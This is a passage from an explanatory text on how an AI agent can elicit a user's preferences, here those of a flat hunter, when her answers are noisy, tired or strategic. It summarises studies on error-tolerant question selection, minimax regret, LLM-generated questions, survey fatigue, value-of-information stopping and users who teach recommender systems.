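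Errors reduce the information in an answer so steeply that making questions easier can help more than adding questions. Suppose the agent only has to tell whether Ana values her time at €4 or €8 a minute, and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. She gets the €150 question wrong 27% of the time, so her answer carries 0.16 bits of information. Asking whether she would pay €300 to save 50 minutes tests the same threshold of €6 a minute with twice as much at stake. Her error rate falls to 12%, and the answer carries 0.47 bits. This works only if the fiftieth minute matters to her as much as the first, and if she can picture such a long journey well enough to judge it.

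The agent can't keep the questions easy. As it narrows down the value of a minute, the remaining possibilities get closer together, and the questions that separate them require Ana to choose between options she values almost equally.

### When the same mistake comes back

These figures assume that errors are independent from one answer to the next. Suppose €4 and €8 are equally likely, the error rate is 20%, and Ana says yes to the same €150 question three times. If her errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds on €8 by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Three of them multiply the odds by 64, and the agent's belief in €8 rises from 50% to 98.5%. If an error on the first answer would recur every time, the second and third answers add no information, and the belief stays at 80%. If recurring and one-off errors contribute equally to the 20%, three matching answers bring the belief to 89%, and further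 repeats hardly raise it.

Chen and Wong (2024), in *Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback*, call the two kinds random and persistent errors. In their example of a persistent error, a buyer always picks a car reduced from $10,000 to $5,000 over a slightly better $5,000 car.

The agent can instead ask different questions about the same trade-off. It could ask Ana whether she would pay €90 more to live 15 minutes nearer, or whether a rent cut of €150 would make up for 25 more minutes of travel. Both come to €6 a minute, like the original question. If her errors on these questions are independent of her error on the original, three answers pointing to €8 again give it a probability of 98.5%. But the new questions have to differ in whatever caused the mistake. Changing the numbers is enough if she misread 15 as 50, but if monthly prices make the rent look small to her, every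 question with a monthly price has the same problem.

### Tolerating a few wrong answers

Chen and Wong designed two algorithms that handle both kinds of error without repeating a question. The algorithms search a database for the option a person likes best, assuming its utility is a weighted sum of a few attributes such as price and location. They discard a set of weights only when it contradicts more than *k* answers. They stop once at most 2*k* + 1 options could still be the favourite, and the person picks from that shortlist. If she has made no more than *k* errors, her favourite is on it.

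Pairwise comparisons can always cut the shortlist to 2*k* + 1 options or fewer while allowing for *k* errors. If *m* options survive after the person has compared every pair of them, those comparisons produced *m*(*m* − 1)/2 losses. No survivor can have lost more than *k* times, so *m*(*m* − 1)/2 is at most *km*, which means *m* is at most 2*k* + 1. A shortlist of five therefore allows for two errors.

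One algorithm, SS, tracks a random sample of weights. Its better version asks the comparison that divides the surviving options most evenly, favoring those that fit the answers best. The other, FC, starts by looking for cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle proves that at least one answer was wrong, which lets the algorithm rule out options faster. Chen and Wong prove that FC's expected number of questions grows no faster than necessary. SS has no such guarantee but needed fewer questions in their tests.

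When simulated users erred 15% of the time, both algorithms found the favourite more than 75% of the time, while every other algorithm tested fell below 65%. One of those, which repeats each question and takes the majority answer, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when errors were persistent instead of random. Much of the decline at high error rates occurs because users more often make more errors than the algorithms allow. At Chen and Wong's default error rate of 5%, a person answering 12 questions has a 98% chance of making two errors or fewer, but at 14.6% the chance is only 75%.

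Chen and Wong also tested SS on 25 people choosing among 1,000 Airbnb rentals in Amsterdam. The shortlist of up to five included the person's favourite more than 90% of the time, where "favourite" means the best rental that any of the tested algorithms had found for them. Chen and Wong estimate that participants made 16 errors in 272 answers, about 6%. They counted the smallest number of errors that could explain each result, so the real rate may be higher. Tolerating errors also had a drawback, since SS did worse than two rivals with less protection against errors, or none, when the researchers stopped every algorithm after ten questions.

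Chen and Wong's guarantee assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, and their second experiment shows how this can fail. They showed people the list price and percentage discount of each rental. Of the 21 people who turned out to care about the final price, seven found that a rental they had picked cost more than they expected, and five had missed their favourite. Someone who overrates discounts can go wrong on every pair that includes a discount, and so quickly use up an allowance of two errors, unless they are also shown the final price.

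Escamocher and colleagues also count contradictions but don't set a fixed limit on how many to allow. Their method looks for an option that is best under all the utility functions that fit the answers most closely. It needs no prior and is fast enough for live use. They consider Bayesian updating often too slow for that.

### Planning for the worst case

Bayesian selection scores a question by its average result. It needs a prior and a response model, and is reliable only if both are roughly right. *Minimax regret* uses no probabilities. The agent keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far, calculates the most Ana could lose by choosing each flat, and recommends the flat with the smallest maximum loss.

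Suppose a minute could be worth anything from €3 to €10 to Ana, and the €965 flat, 26 minutes from her office, is again available as a middle option. The worst possible regret is €100 a month for the far flat, €75 for the near flat and €25 for the middle flat, so the agent recommends the middle one. A common rule is to ask her next to choose between the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most, here the near flat. If Ana prefers the near flat, a minute must be worth at least €7.73 to her. The near flat is then the best of the three for every value still possible, and the worst possible regret is zero. If she prefers the middle flat, the worst possible regret falls to €23.

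As long as Ana makes no mistakes, this upper bound on her regret cannot rise. But suppose a minute is really worth €5 to her and she taps the near flat by accident. The agent calculates a worst-case regret of zero and stops asking, but she ends up €30 a month worse off than with the middle flat.

Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* fixes this by giving each answer a confidence level, such as 0.7. Utility functions that contradict the answer then keep a "possibility" of 0.3 instead of dropping to zero. After Ana's accidental tap, the near flat's worst-case regret would be 0.7 × €0 + 0.3 × €75 = €22.50, so the agent would have a reason to keep asking questions.

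Their method also detects contradictions. If Ana's next answer implies that a minute is worth less than €7.73, every utility function contradicts at least one answer, and none has a possibility above 0.3. The gap between the highest possibility and 1 measures how badly the answers conflict. In Bayesian updating, rescaling the probabilities hides such a conflict unless the agent also checks how improbable the answers were.

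Adam and Destercke ran 200 simulations in which 30% of a person's answers were random. Half of those would be right by chance, so about 15% of all answers were wrong. On a scale where every option's utility lies between 0 and 1, the average regret was 0.105 for ordinary minimax regret and 0.044 for their method at a confidence of 0.7. Their program stopped as soon as it detected a contradiction, sometimes after only three questions, and didn't try to find the wrong answer. It also can't distinguish a wrong answer from a utility function of the wrong form. It detected contradictions for simulated people who judged options mainly by their worst feature, because it had assumed a plain weighted sum.

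Vayanos and colleagues assume that errors in the answers stay within a set limit. They then look for the questions that lead to the best recommendation in the worst case, which combines the least favourable preferences and errors that the limit allows. In a simple version for Ana, the agent might assume that her answers are off by up to €20 a month. Her preference for the near flat over the middle one would then show that a minute is worth at least €5.91, instead of €7.73. This allows for wavering between options she values almost equally, but it wouldn't have covered the accidental tap that cost her €30.

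The approach takes a lot of computation. Vayanos and colleagues show that finding the best questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their exact formulation for a questionnaire fixed in advance grows exponentially with the number of questions. For questions that adapt to the answers, they solve a series of these fixed problems, which gives a cautious approximation.

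| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian selection | A prior and a response model | Good results on average, if both are right | High for detailed models |
| Ordinary minimax regret | No errors, and the right form of utility function | A ceiling on regret that never rises | Low |
| Vayanos and colleagues | Errors within a set limit | A ceiling on regret within that limit | Exponential in the number of questions |
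| Adam and Destercke | A confidence level for each answer | A ceiling on regret while answers are consistent, and a flag when they conflict | Moderate, if questions and attributes are few |
| Chen and Wong | Independent errors, with a maximum rate | A minimum chance that the favourite is on the shortlist | Usually under a second per question |
| Escamocher and colleagues | Independent errors at a constant rate | A known chance of finding the best option as answers accumulate | Low |

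For Ana, a Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior is probably the better choice, because it won't use up questions on preferences that hardly anyone has. A worst-case method suits the problem that motivated Vayanos and colleagues, who wanted to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating scarce housing among homeless people. Nobody had a record of past choices to build a prior from, and a poor recommendation could harm thousands.

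### Questions written by language models

All these methods need a list of possible preferences and a list of questions, and language models can now write both. In BED-LLM, the model proposes at least 15 hypotheses about what the person has in mind and 15 candidate questions. It then estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and the program asks the question with the highest information gain.

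Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM mainly on the game of 20 Questions, where the targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. GPT-4o identified 45% of the celebrities when simply told to ask good questions, and 86% with BED-LLM. It identified 64% when BED-LLM lacked the term that accounts for unpredictable answers. Across all the models and categories, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simple prompting. It also led to better film recommendations after five multiple-choice questions, although the same language model played each user and rated the films.

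A language model gave the answers in these tests, with no deliberate errors. When the questioner and the answerer were different models, they sometimes disagreed about the right answer, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. Actual mistakes could do more damage, because BED-LLM allows for uncertain answers when it chooses a question but then deletes any hypothesis under which the answer it received had less than a 20% chance. It also checks new hypotheses against every earlier answer, so one mistake can exclude the correct hypothesis for the rest of the conversation.

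A request for medical advice or help with a maths problem can involve 20 to 30 preferences about the reply, such as its tone or level of detail, but a given user cares about only two to four of them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Pep, a method that learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. Pep then asks a new user five questions, uses the answers to update its estimates by Bayes' rule, and predicts the rest of the user's profile.

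Bose and colleagues scored the final replies on a scale where 0% is a generic reply and 100% is one written with the user's full profile. Pep averaged 80.8%, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%. On maths problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions whatever they answered. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored 75.5%, so Pep's five questions added only about five points. Choosing questions adaptively rather than at random saved one question. Most of Pep's advantage over the trained model therefore comes from using correlations between preferences.

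Pep's simulated users answered from fixed profiles without deliberate errors. Bose and colleagues list noisy and inconsistent preferences as a further challenge for real use. The correlations Pep learns between preferences could help, because several related answers can outweigh a wrong one. But the same correlations also let each wrong answer shift predictions about preferences that Pep never asked about.

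Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, combine targeted questions with explanations. For example, a person may show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee but pay little attention to one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and resets its beliefs about the neglected one. A language model filters out irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple. Information gain then favours pairs of movements that differ in the neglected feature, and these come with an explanation that directs the person's attention to it.

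The simulated people in this study made errors, following the Boltzmann model. After five questions, resetting the beliefs in this way improved the results by 13% on average over standard question selection. In a study with 12 real participants, the reset and the explanation each helped, and the combination helped most. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation, and their rated workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Merker and colleagues don't report how often participants answered wrongly. They also told participants what the robot should aim for, so the study tested how well people convey a given goal, which may be easier than working out their own.

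Directing a person's attention to one feature can hide how they trade it off against the others. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but results got worse with more answers because those answers gave no information about the other features. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the rest. An agent that told Ana to think only about her commute would never learn how much rent she would pay to shorten it.

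## Limiting effort and fatigue, and deciding when to stop

The selection methods above mostly treat Ana's error rate as fixed, but it may rise as she loses patience. Every question also takes her time, so the agent has to watch for careless answers and decide when to stop.

### Signs of satisficing

The earlier account of satisficing comes from a 1991 paper by the psychologist Jon Krosnick. Krosnick also described a milder form, in which people search their memory incompletely or weigh what they find in a biased way.

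Satisficing depends partly on the difficulty of the question and on the person's ability and motivation. Difficulty depends on the wording, how hard the relevant facts are to recall, and distractions. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, so Ana may be good at judging train journeys and poor at judging heating systems. Her motivation depends on how much the topic matters to her, whether she believes her answers will change anything, and how tired she is. The agent has most control over difficulty, but it can also help motivate her by showing her how each answer changes the list of flats.

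Krosnick lists most of the signs below. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What an agent can observe in conversation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choices that follow the order of the list | The agent put the best match first |
| Agreeing by default | A yes to a suggestion and later to its opposite | After a single yes, the suggestion may simply have been right |
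| Keeping things as they are | The current arrangement wins every time | Changing it would cost money or effort |
| Repeating one answer | Seven out of ten for every flat | The flats suit her about equally well |
| Saying "don't know" | The words themselves | She has no view, or needs an explanation |
| Picking at random | Only contradictions on repeated questions | The choice is close |
| Answering very fast | Response times, if the software records them | The question was easy, or she had already decided |

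People who satisfice tend to pick an early option from a list they read on a screen, but a late one from a list they hear, because the last items are still fresh in memory. When a voice assistant reads out the options, choosing the last one is therefore stronger evidence of satisficing than choosing the first.

Satisficing can also make answers look better than they are. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* reports an experiment that tested this with university students and paid respondents. If Ana gives every flat a seven, her ratings are perfectly consistent, but the agent can't learn from them which flats she prefers.

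### Whether answers get worse with length

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, tried to find out when people stop paying attention. They recruited 4,921 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,613 from a commercial survey panel. Each person made 30 choices between two invented candidates for US president, described by 4 to 20 features. Party and education always appeared, and they should have predicted people's choices less and less well if people stopped reading.

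Candidates' attributes influenced choices only slightly less as the survey went on. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, a candidate's party shifted the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. For education the figures were 19, 15 and 14. Most of the decline came between the first and second choices, which is too early for fatigue. The commercial panel gave similar results. A later study, *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019), varied the number of features describing Senate candidates or hotel rooms, and again found only modest increases in satisficing.

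This test could miss someone who started reading only the party, because party would then predict their choices very well. However, the effects of other features, such as age and military service, also held steady.

These respondents differ from a busy user. They earned $1.25 for the survey, hardly any dropped out, and many had already taken a large number of surveys. Ana earns nothing for answering and can close the app, but she has more reason to answer carefully because she will live in the flat, whereas the survey's election was imaginary. Bansak and colleagues warn that fatigue may set in sooner among people with less experience or weaker incentives, or on less familiar subjects.

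Much longer interviews wear people down. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (2023) reports on household surveys in rural Liberia and Malawi that lasted two and a half hours on average, with the questions in random order. An extra hour of interviewing raised the probability of skipping a question by between 10% and 64%, depending on the question. It also lowered total reported food spending by 25%, because people skipped more of the items in the total.

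Researchers at IFPRI, a food policy institute, randomised the order in which interviewers asked about household members' work, and found that respondents reported fewer activities for members who came later. Each reported activity led to several follow-up questions, so a tired respondent could finish sooner by reporting fewer activities. Similarly, if an agent asks Ana three more questions every time she mentions a wish, she may learn to stop mentioning her wishes.

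Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite studies of online surveys in which longer questionnaires produced more "don't know" answers and more people gave up partway. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, describes the effect of length as less certain for web surveys than for other kinds.

*The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) found that asking more questions can make predictions of a person's choices worse. In one study, 1,308 people answered 20 questions about receiving a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later. The researchers estimated each person's patience after every question and used it to predict the person's choices in a different set of questions about money and time. These predictions were best after seven to nine questions and then got worse. Predictions of everyday behaviour, such as smoking and flossing, and of credit scores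 stopped improving after about six or seven questions but did not clearly get worse.

Another study tracked the eye movements of 70 people as they made 20 choices, each among four laptops. They looked at 77% of the information on the first question and 61% on the last, and increasingly concentrated on a few features. The researchers used the answers to predict which laptop each person would pick from a separate set of six. When people made that pick after the 20 questions, predictions based on only their first six answers gave the chosen laptop an average probability of 69%. Using more answers lowered that probability.

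Li and colleagues attribute this to *adaptation*, in which people develop shortcuts that suit the format of the questions and may not carry over to real decisions. Boredom could contribute, and people could be looking at less information because they have become familiar with the screen. In the money study, the questions also got harder, because a program chose each one to be close to the person's point of indifference. The laptop study used fixed questions but had only 70 participants.

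These results don't contradict Bansak and colleagues, who tested whether a group kept choosing the same way within one task. People can settle into a habit that predicts their next answer in the task but not what they do outside it. By the tenth pair of flats, Ana may be comparing only the rents because they are easiest to compare. Her answers would be consistent, and the agent would become confident that she values her time less than she does.

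### When a rater's state changes

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress can also change which AI replies paid raters reward. For instance, someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to favour replies that comfort the user at length over replies that move on to advice.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such a shift. Their paper contains a hypothesis, illustrative calculations, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Existing evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from work that involves ranking replies.

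Their calculation shows why a shift would matter if it exists. If raters make 20% of comparisons while stressed, and stress raises their chance of preferring the comforting reply from 50% to 65%, the share of all comparisons favouring that reply rises to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not change this share. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the comforting reply 0.12 higher than the alternative. Further training then multiplies the odds of producing it by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where λ here is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

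Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't increase the average shift.

The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting replies grows as they read more distressing material. Only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test this. Outsiders can check whether finished models are especially comforting on prompts about trauma or loneliness, but a company may have trained them to be. Even if a rater's preference drifted toward comforting replies during a session, distressing material might not be the cause, since Li and colleagues' participants changed how they made choices without seeing any. A convincing test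 would randomly vary what raters read before they judge the same pairs of replies.

An agent with one user can have a small version of this problem. If Ana's train is delayed and the agent asks her three questions about commuting that evening, her answers may all overstate what a minute is worth to her. One question at the weekend would be a better check.

### When another question is worth asking

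The agent should ask another question only if it expects the answer to improve the final decision by more than the question costs Ana. With *c* for that cost, it asks the best available question as long as

$$\max_q\big[\text{decision value}(q)\big] > c.$$

The value of an answer and the nuisance of the question must be measured in the same units and over the same period. In Ana's original problem, €4 and €8 a minute are equally likely, and she answers with a 10% error rate. Her first answer lowers the expected regret from €25 to €5 a month, so it is worth €240 over a twelve-month lease. Suppose she would pay €2 to avoid each question. If her errors are independent, the next two answers are worth €43 together, and the two after that about €12. The sixth and seventh would be worth only €3.50 together, less than the €4 she would pay to avoid them, so the agent should stop after five. For a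 one-week stay, the first answer would be worth about €4.60 and the next two less than €1 together, so the agent should stop after one.

A second answer can't improve the decision on its own, so the later answers come in pairs. An agent that looks only one question ahead would therefore miss the €43.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the one-question-ahead rule to language models, with a fixed penalty per question. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, which someone has to set for each task. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. It also takes the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in the animal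 guessing game, so the same level of doubt justified more questions in diagnosis.

The experimenters still had to choose the cost, and they kept it constant. As a person tires, the cost of each question rises and the value of each answer falls. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the formula in the previous section shows that the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, so one early answer can carry as much information as four or five late ones. The agent would need to take the majority of nine answers with a 30% error rate to match the reliability of a single answer with a 10% error rate.

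Fatigue also reduces the value of further answers in euros. After Ana's first careful answer, two more careful ones are worth €43 over the lease. If her error rate has risen to 30%, two more are worth nothing, because the first answer outweighs them even if both contradict it. Three more would be worth €6 in total. Bansak and colleagues found no decline nearly this steep over 30 choices, so an agent shouldn't assume one. It can check for one by repeating an early question late in the session.

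### Who loses when the agent guesses

An agent that stops early fills the gaps with guesses, usually from what other people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study who pays for this. In their model, each user has a yes-or-no preference on *n* features. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference then flips with some probability. The agent asks about *k* features and guesses the rest. With *B* for the number of wrong guesses, the user's score is

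$$U = n - k - B.$$

Suppose there are six features, 90% of renters belong to the larger group, and no preferences flip. If the agent asks nothing and guesses the majority taste, majority renters score 6 and minority renters score 0, for an average of 5.4. One question would reveal which group a renter belongs to but take away one point, so everyone would score 5. An agent that maximises the average therefore asks nothing and gets every feature wrong for one renter in ten. Asking would give each minority renter five more points, but for each of them, nine majority renters would lose one point.

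Park and colleagues also consider measures of welfare that give more weight to people who do badly. One such measure, the average of the square roots of the scores, is 2.20 without the question and 2.24 with it, so the agent should ask. But stronger concern for the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions. When some preferences flip at random, a user could disagree with every guess no matter how many questions the agent asks. If only that worst case counts, asking nothing is best in the model.

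One test of the idea used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The agent had to work out which two kinds each person ranked highest, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average score. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number was nine, and with an even stronger one, it was all ten.

The model assumes that everyone answers correctly and finds questions equally burdensome, and that the agent knows exactly how common each taste is. The possibility of wrong answers would make things worse for users with unusual tastes. If Ana belongs to the minority of 10% and says so truthfully, an agent that assumes a 14.6% error rate should be only 39% confident that she does. It would keep guessing the majority taste for the features it hasn't asked about until she answered a second question. Users like Ana, whom guessing already serves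 worst, would therefore also have to answer the most questions.

### Comparing the remedies

Dropping questions that can't change the decision saves effort. Merely shortening a questionnaire may achieve little. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes an Austrian experiment from 2021 in which a 35-minute questionnaire had only a slightly higher response rate than a 50-minute version. Deeper cuts leave the agent to guess more, which harms people like Ana in the last example.

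Asking the most valuable questions first adds no work. Ana answers them when she is least tired and least set in her shortcuts, and the agent loses less information if she leaves early. The agent should still make the first question easy to understand, because misreading it would distort the choice of every later question.

Breaks can relieve tiredness, but Ana may keep comparing only the rents unless the agent also changes the format. She also might not come back after a break, or the flat might be gone by then. Knowing the questions beforehand doesn't seem to help much. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* reports similar fatigue in phone surveys whose respondents had seen the questions before, which suggests that mental effort is a cause.

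An agent can act on a stated assumption and let the user correct it, instead of asking first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting now. When planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Language models simulated the users in these tests.

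A real person may let a wrong assumption stand, since accepting whatever is already in place is a form of satisficing. Suppose the agent tells Ana that it has counted her commute door to door, and it is 80% sure that this assumption is right. If she never corrects a right assumption but lets a wrong one pass 40% of the time, her silence should raise the agent's confidence only to 91%. That is enough to draw up a shortlist, which she can still change, but perhaps not to sign a lease.

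Measuring response times takes no effort from Ana, but the times are ambiguous. The agent should compare them with her usual speed on questions of similar length and difficulty. It can then use them to adjust λ, the response model's probability that she wasn't paying attention. If the agent raises λ from 2% to 50% after a suspiciously fast answer, that answer can shift the odds by a factor of at most 3, instead of 99. If the question matters, the agent can ask it again in another form.

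## When one user answers to influence the agent's next move

Ana may also give an untrue answer when she is alert and knows what she wants. A *strategic answer* is one that departs from the literal truth because the person wants to influence what the agent does. Such answers need not be hostile. People often give them because they want the agent to serve them well and doubt that a truthful answer would achieve this.

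### Teaching, compensating and hiding

Some people exaggerate so that the system learns faster. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they ever try to "talk" to recommendation algorithms or hide things from them. One respondent who loves punk had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands.

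Others compensate for a system they believe overreacts. They don't press "like" on a song they enjoy, because they expect that doing so would fill their feed with the same artist. Ana compensates in the same way when she gives a false limit of €950 to stop the agent from overspending.

People also hide things from a system or from the company behind it. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, quote a TikTok user who has a keen interest in religion but prefers to pursue it "somewhere less frivolous". Ana might not mention a bad knee that makes stairs difficult, because she doesn't know who else will find out.

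Ana's motive affects how the agent should interpret her answer. When she exaggerates to teach the agent, her answer reflects a real preference but overstates how much she cares. When she compensates for the agent's overreactions, she may state the opposite of her preference and still get what she wants, as long as the agent keeps overreacting. When she hides something, the agent has to guess, and may send her to a fourth-floor flat without a lift.

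It isn't clear how common this is. Nearly 60% of Haupt and colleagues' respondents said they actively shape their TikTok feed. Cen and colleagues put the share who do something similar at 47%, but they had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will simply pick what they like best at the time rather than act strategically.

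### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues also ran an experiment to observe behaviour directly. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The experiment varied only the instructions. The music player always chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did affected which songs came next.

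At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long participants listened to each song. A third group received no new information.

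The researchers hypothesised that people change their behaviour according to how they think the algorithm works, and that they change it when they expect their behaviour to affect later recommendations. Someone who reacted only to the songs would not change their behaviour for either reason.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
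| Told that likes count more, against told nothing | +2.9 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts more, against told nothing | −3.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Promised recommendations, against not promised any | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

These results support both hypotheses. People who heard that likes count more rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who heard that listening time counts more rated 6.4.

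Participants may partly have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group rated fewer songs although its instructions never mentioned ratings. This isn't a complete answer, because telling people that listening time counts more implies that ratings count less. The promise of recommendations gives better evidence against this explanation, since it also changed behaviour that no instructions had mentioned. However, the information about the algorithm had much the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations, which fits the theory poorly because those who expected them had more reason to act on it.

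In the experiment, people changed how much they told an algorithm and how they told it. Rating more songs is not misreporting, though, and only the survey describes people giving a "like" to songs they hate.

### When the agent takes every click as sincere

If people adapt to an algorithm, a developer can't safely compare clicks under one version with clicks under another. Cen and colleagues point out that a new version might get more likes because its suggestions are worse and people are trying to correct them.

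Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, analyse a film service that sorts viewers into only three groups: those who watch horror, those who watch comedy and those who watch both. If a viewer who likes many horror films and a few comedies clicks on everything she likes, the service puts her in the group that watches both, and half of what it shows her is comedy. She therefore skips even the comedies she would enjoy, which improves her recommendations and gets the service more clicks.

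This becomes a problem when the service changes its algorithm. Because it has no record that she likes any comedies, it may expect to lose clicks by showing fewer toxic films, for example, when it would in fact gain them. Cen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even a tiny change to an algorithm can make such a forecast almost as wrong as possible. This is a worst case, built from particular preferences and a particular change. It also assumes users know exactly how the algorithm works, though the researchers expect imperfect knowledge would only make the problem worse.

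The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose a minute is worth €8 to her, but she has noticed that the agent doubles the weight of everything she says about commuting. She says €4, the agent acts as if she had said €8, and she gets the near flat. If the developer then fixes the overreaction, the agent treats her stored answer as €4 and picks the far flat, which leaves her €50 a month worse off.

This kind of harm can occur even when the agent shares the user's goal. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the service's goal is exactly the same as its users', but people with minority tastes may avoid popular content they would enjoy, for fear that the service will misclassify them as mainstream users.

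### Why a person would teach

In an assistance game, where the agent works towards the person's own goal, the person can benefit from acting against their immediate interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this at face value would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it initially thought all values for a paperclip between 0 and 1 were equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

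People do teach this way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2016, in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Participants who only had to reach the goal took efficient routes. Others knew that another person would watch their route to learn which colours were safe. They made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard learning program, which assumed that people were only doing the task, learned more from the second group.

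A person can also send a signal by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a person cooking with a robot who waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse the robot.

### Ana rejects an acceptable flat

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of person and two kinds of robot. A *literal* person acts on her preferences, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions that best teach a literal robot her preferences, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching.

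Suppose again that a minute is equally likely to be worth €4 or €8 to Ana and, for simplicity, that she never answers by mistake. The agent shows her a sample flat 45 minutes from her office and asks whether she would consider it. If a minute is worth €4, she certainly would. If it is worth €8, the flat is only just acceptable, and she says yes half the time if she answers literally.

For a literal agent, a no proves that a minute is worth €8, because at €4 she would have said yes. A yes leaves some doubt:

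$$P(€8 \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If Ana is answering to teach the agent, she anticipates this. When saving a minute of commuting is worth €8 to her, she always rejects the flat, even though she could live in it, to show the agent that her commute matters most. A pedagogic agent expects her to do this, so it treats a yes as proof that a minute is worth €4 to her.

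Both agents draw the same correct conclusion from a no, but they draw different conclusions from a yes. Suppose they must now choose between the far flat, the near flat and the €965 flat 26 minutes away. After a no, both take the near flat. After a yes, the literal agent takes the €965 flat, which is a reasonable choice at either value, and the pedagogic agent takes the far flat.

| Ana | Agent | What the agent concludes from a yes | Expected regret a month |
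|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | €4 for certain, which is always right | €0 |
| Teaching | Literal | €4 with 67% probability | €4.50 |
| Literal | Literal | €4 with 67% probability | €5.25 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | €4 for certain, which is wrong one time in three | €12.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order, apart from ties, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching person, so the literal robot can't do better with her. The teaching person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with her. A literal robot paired with a teaching person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

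An agent can still do better by assuming that the user is teaching it. In Ana's case, this assumption has the lower expected regret if the agent is more than 62% sure beforehand that she is teaching.

### Robots that expect real people to teach

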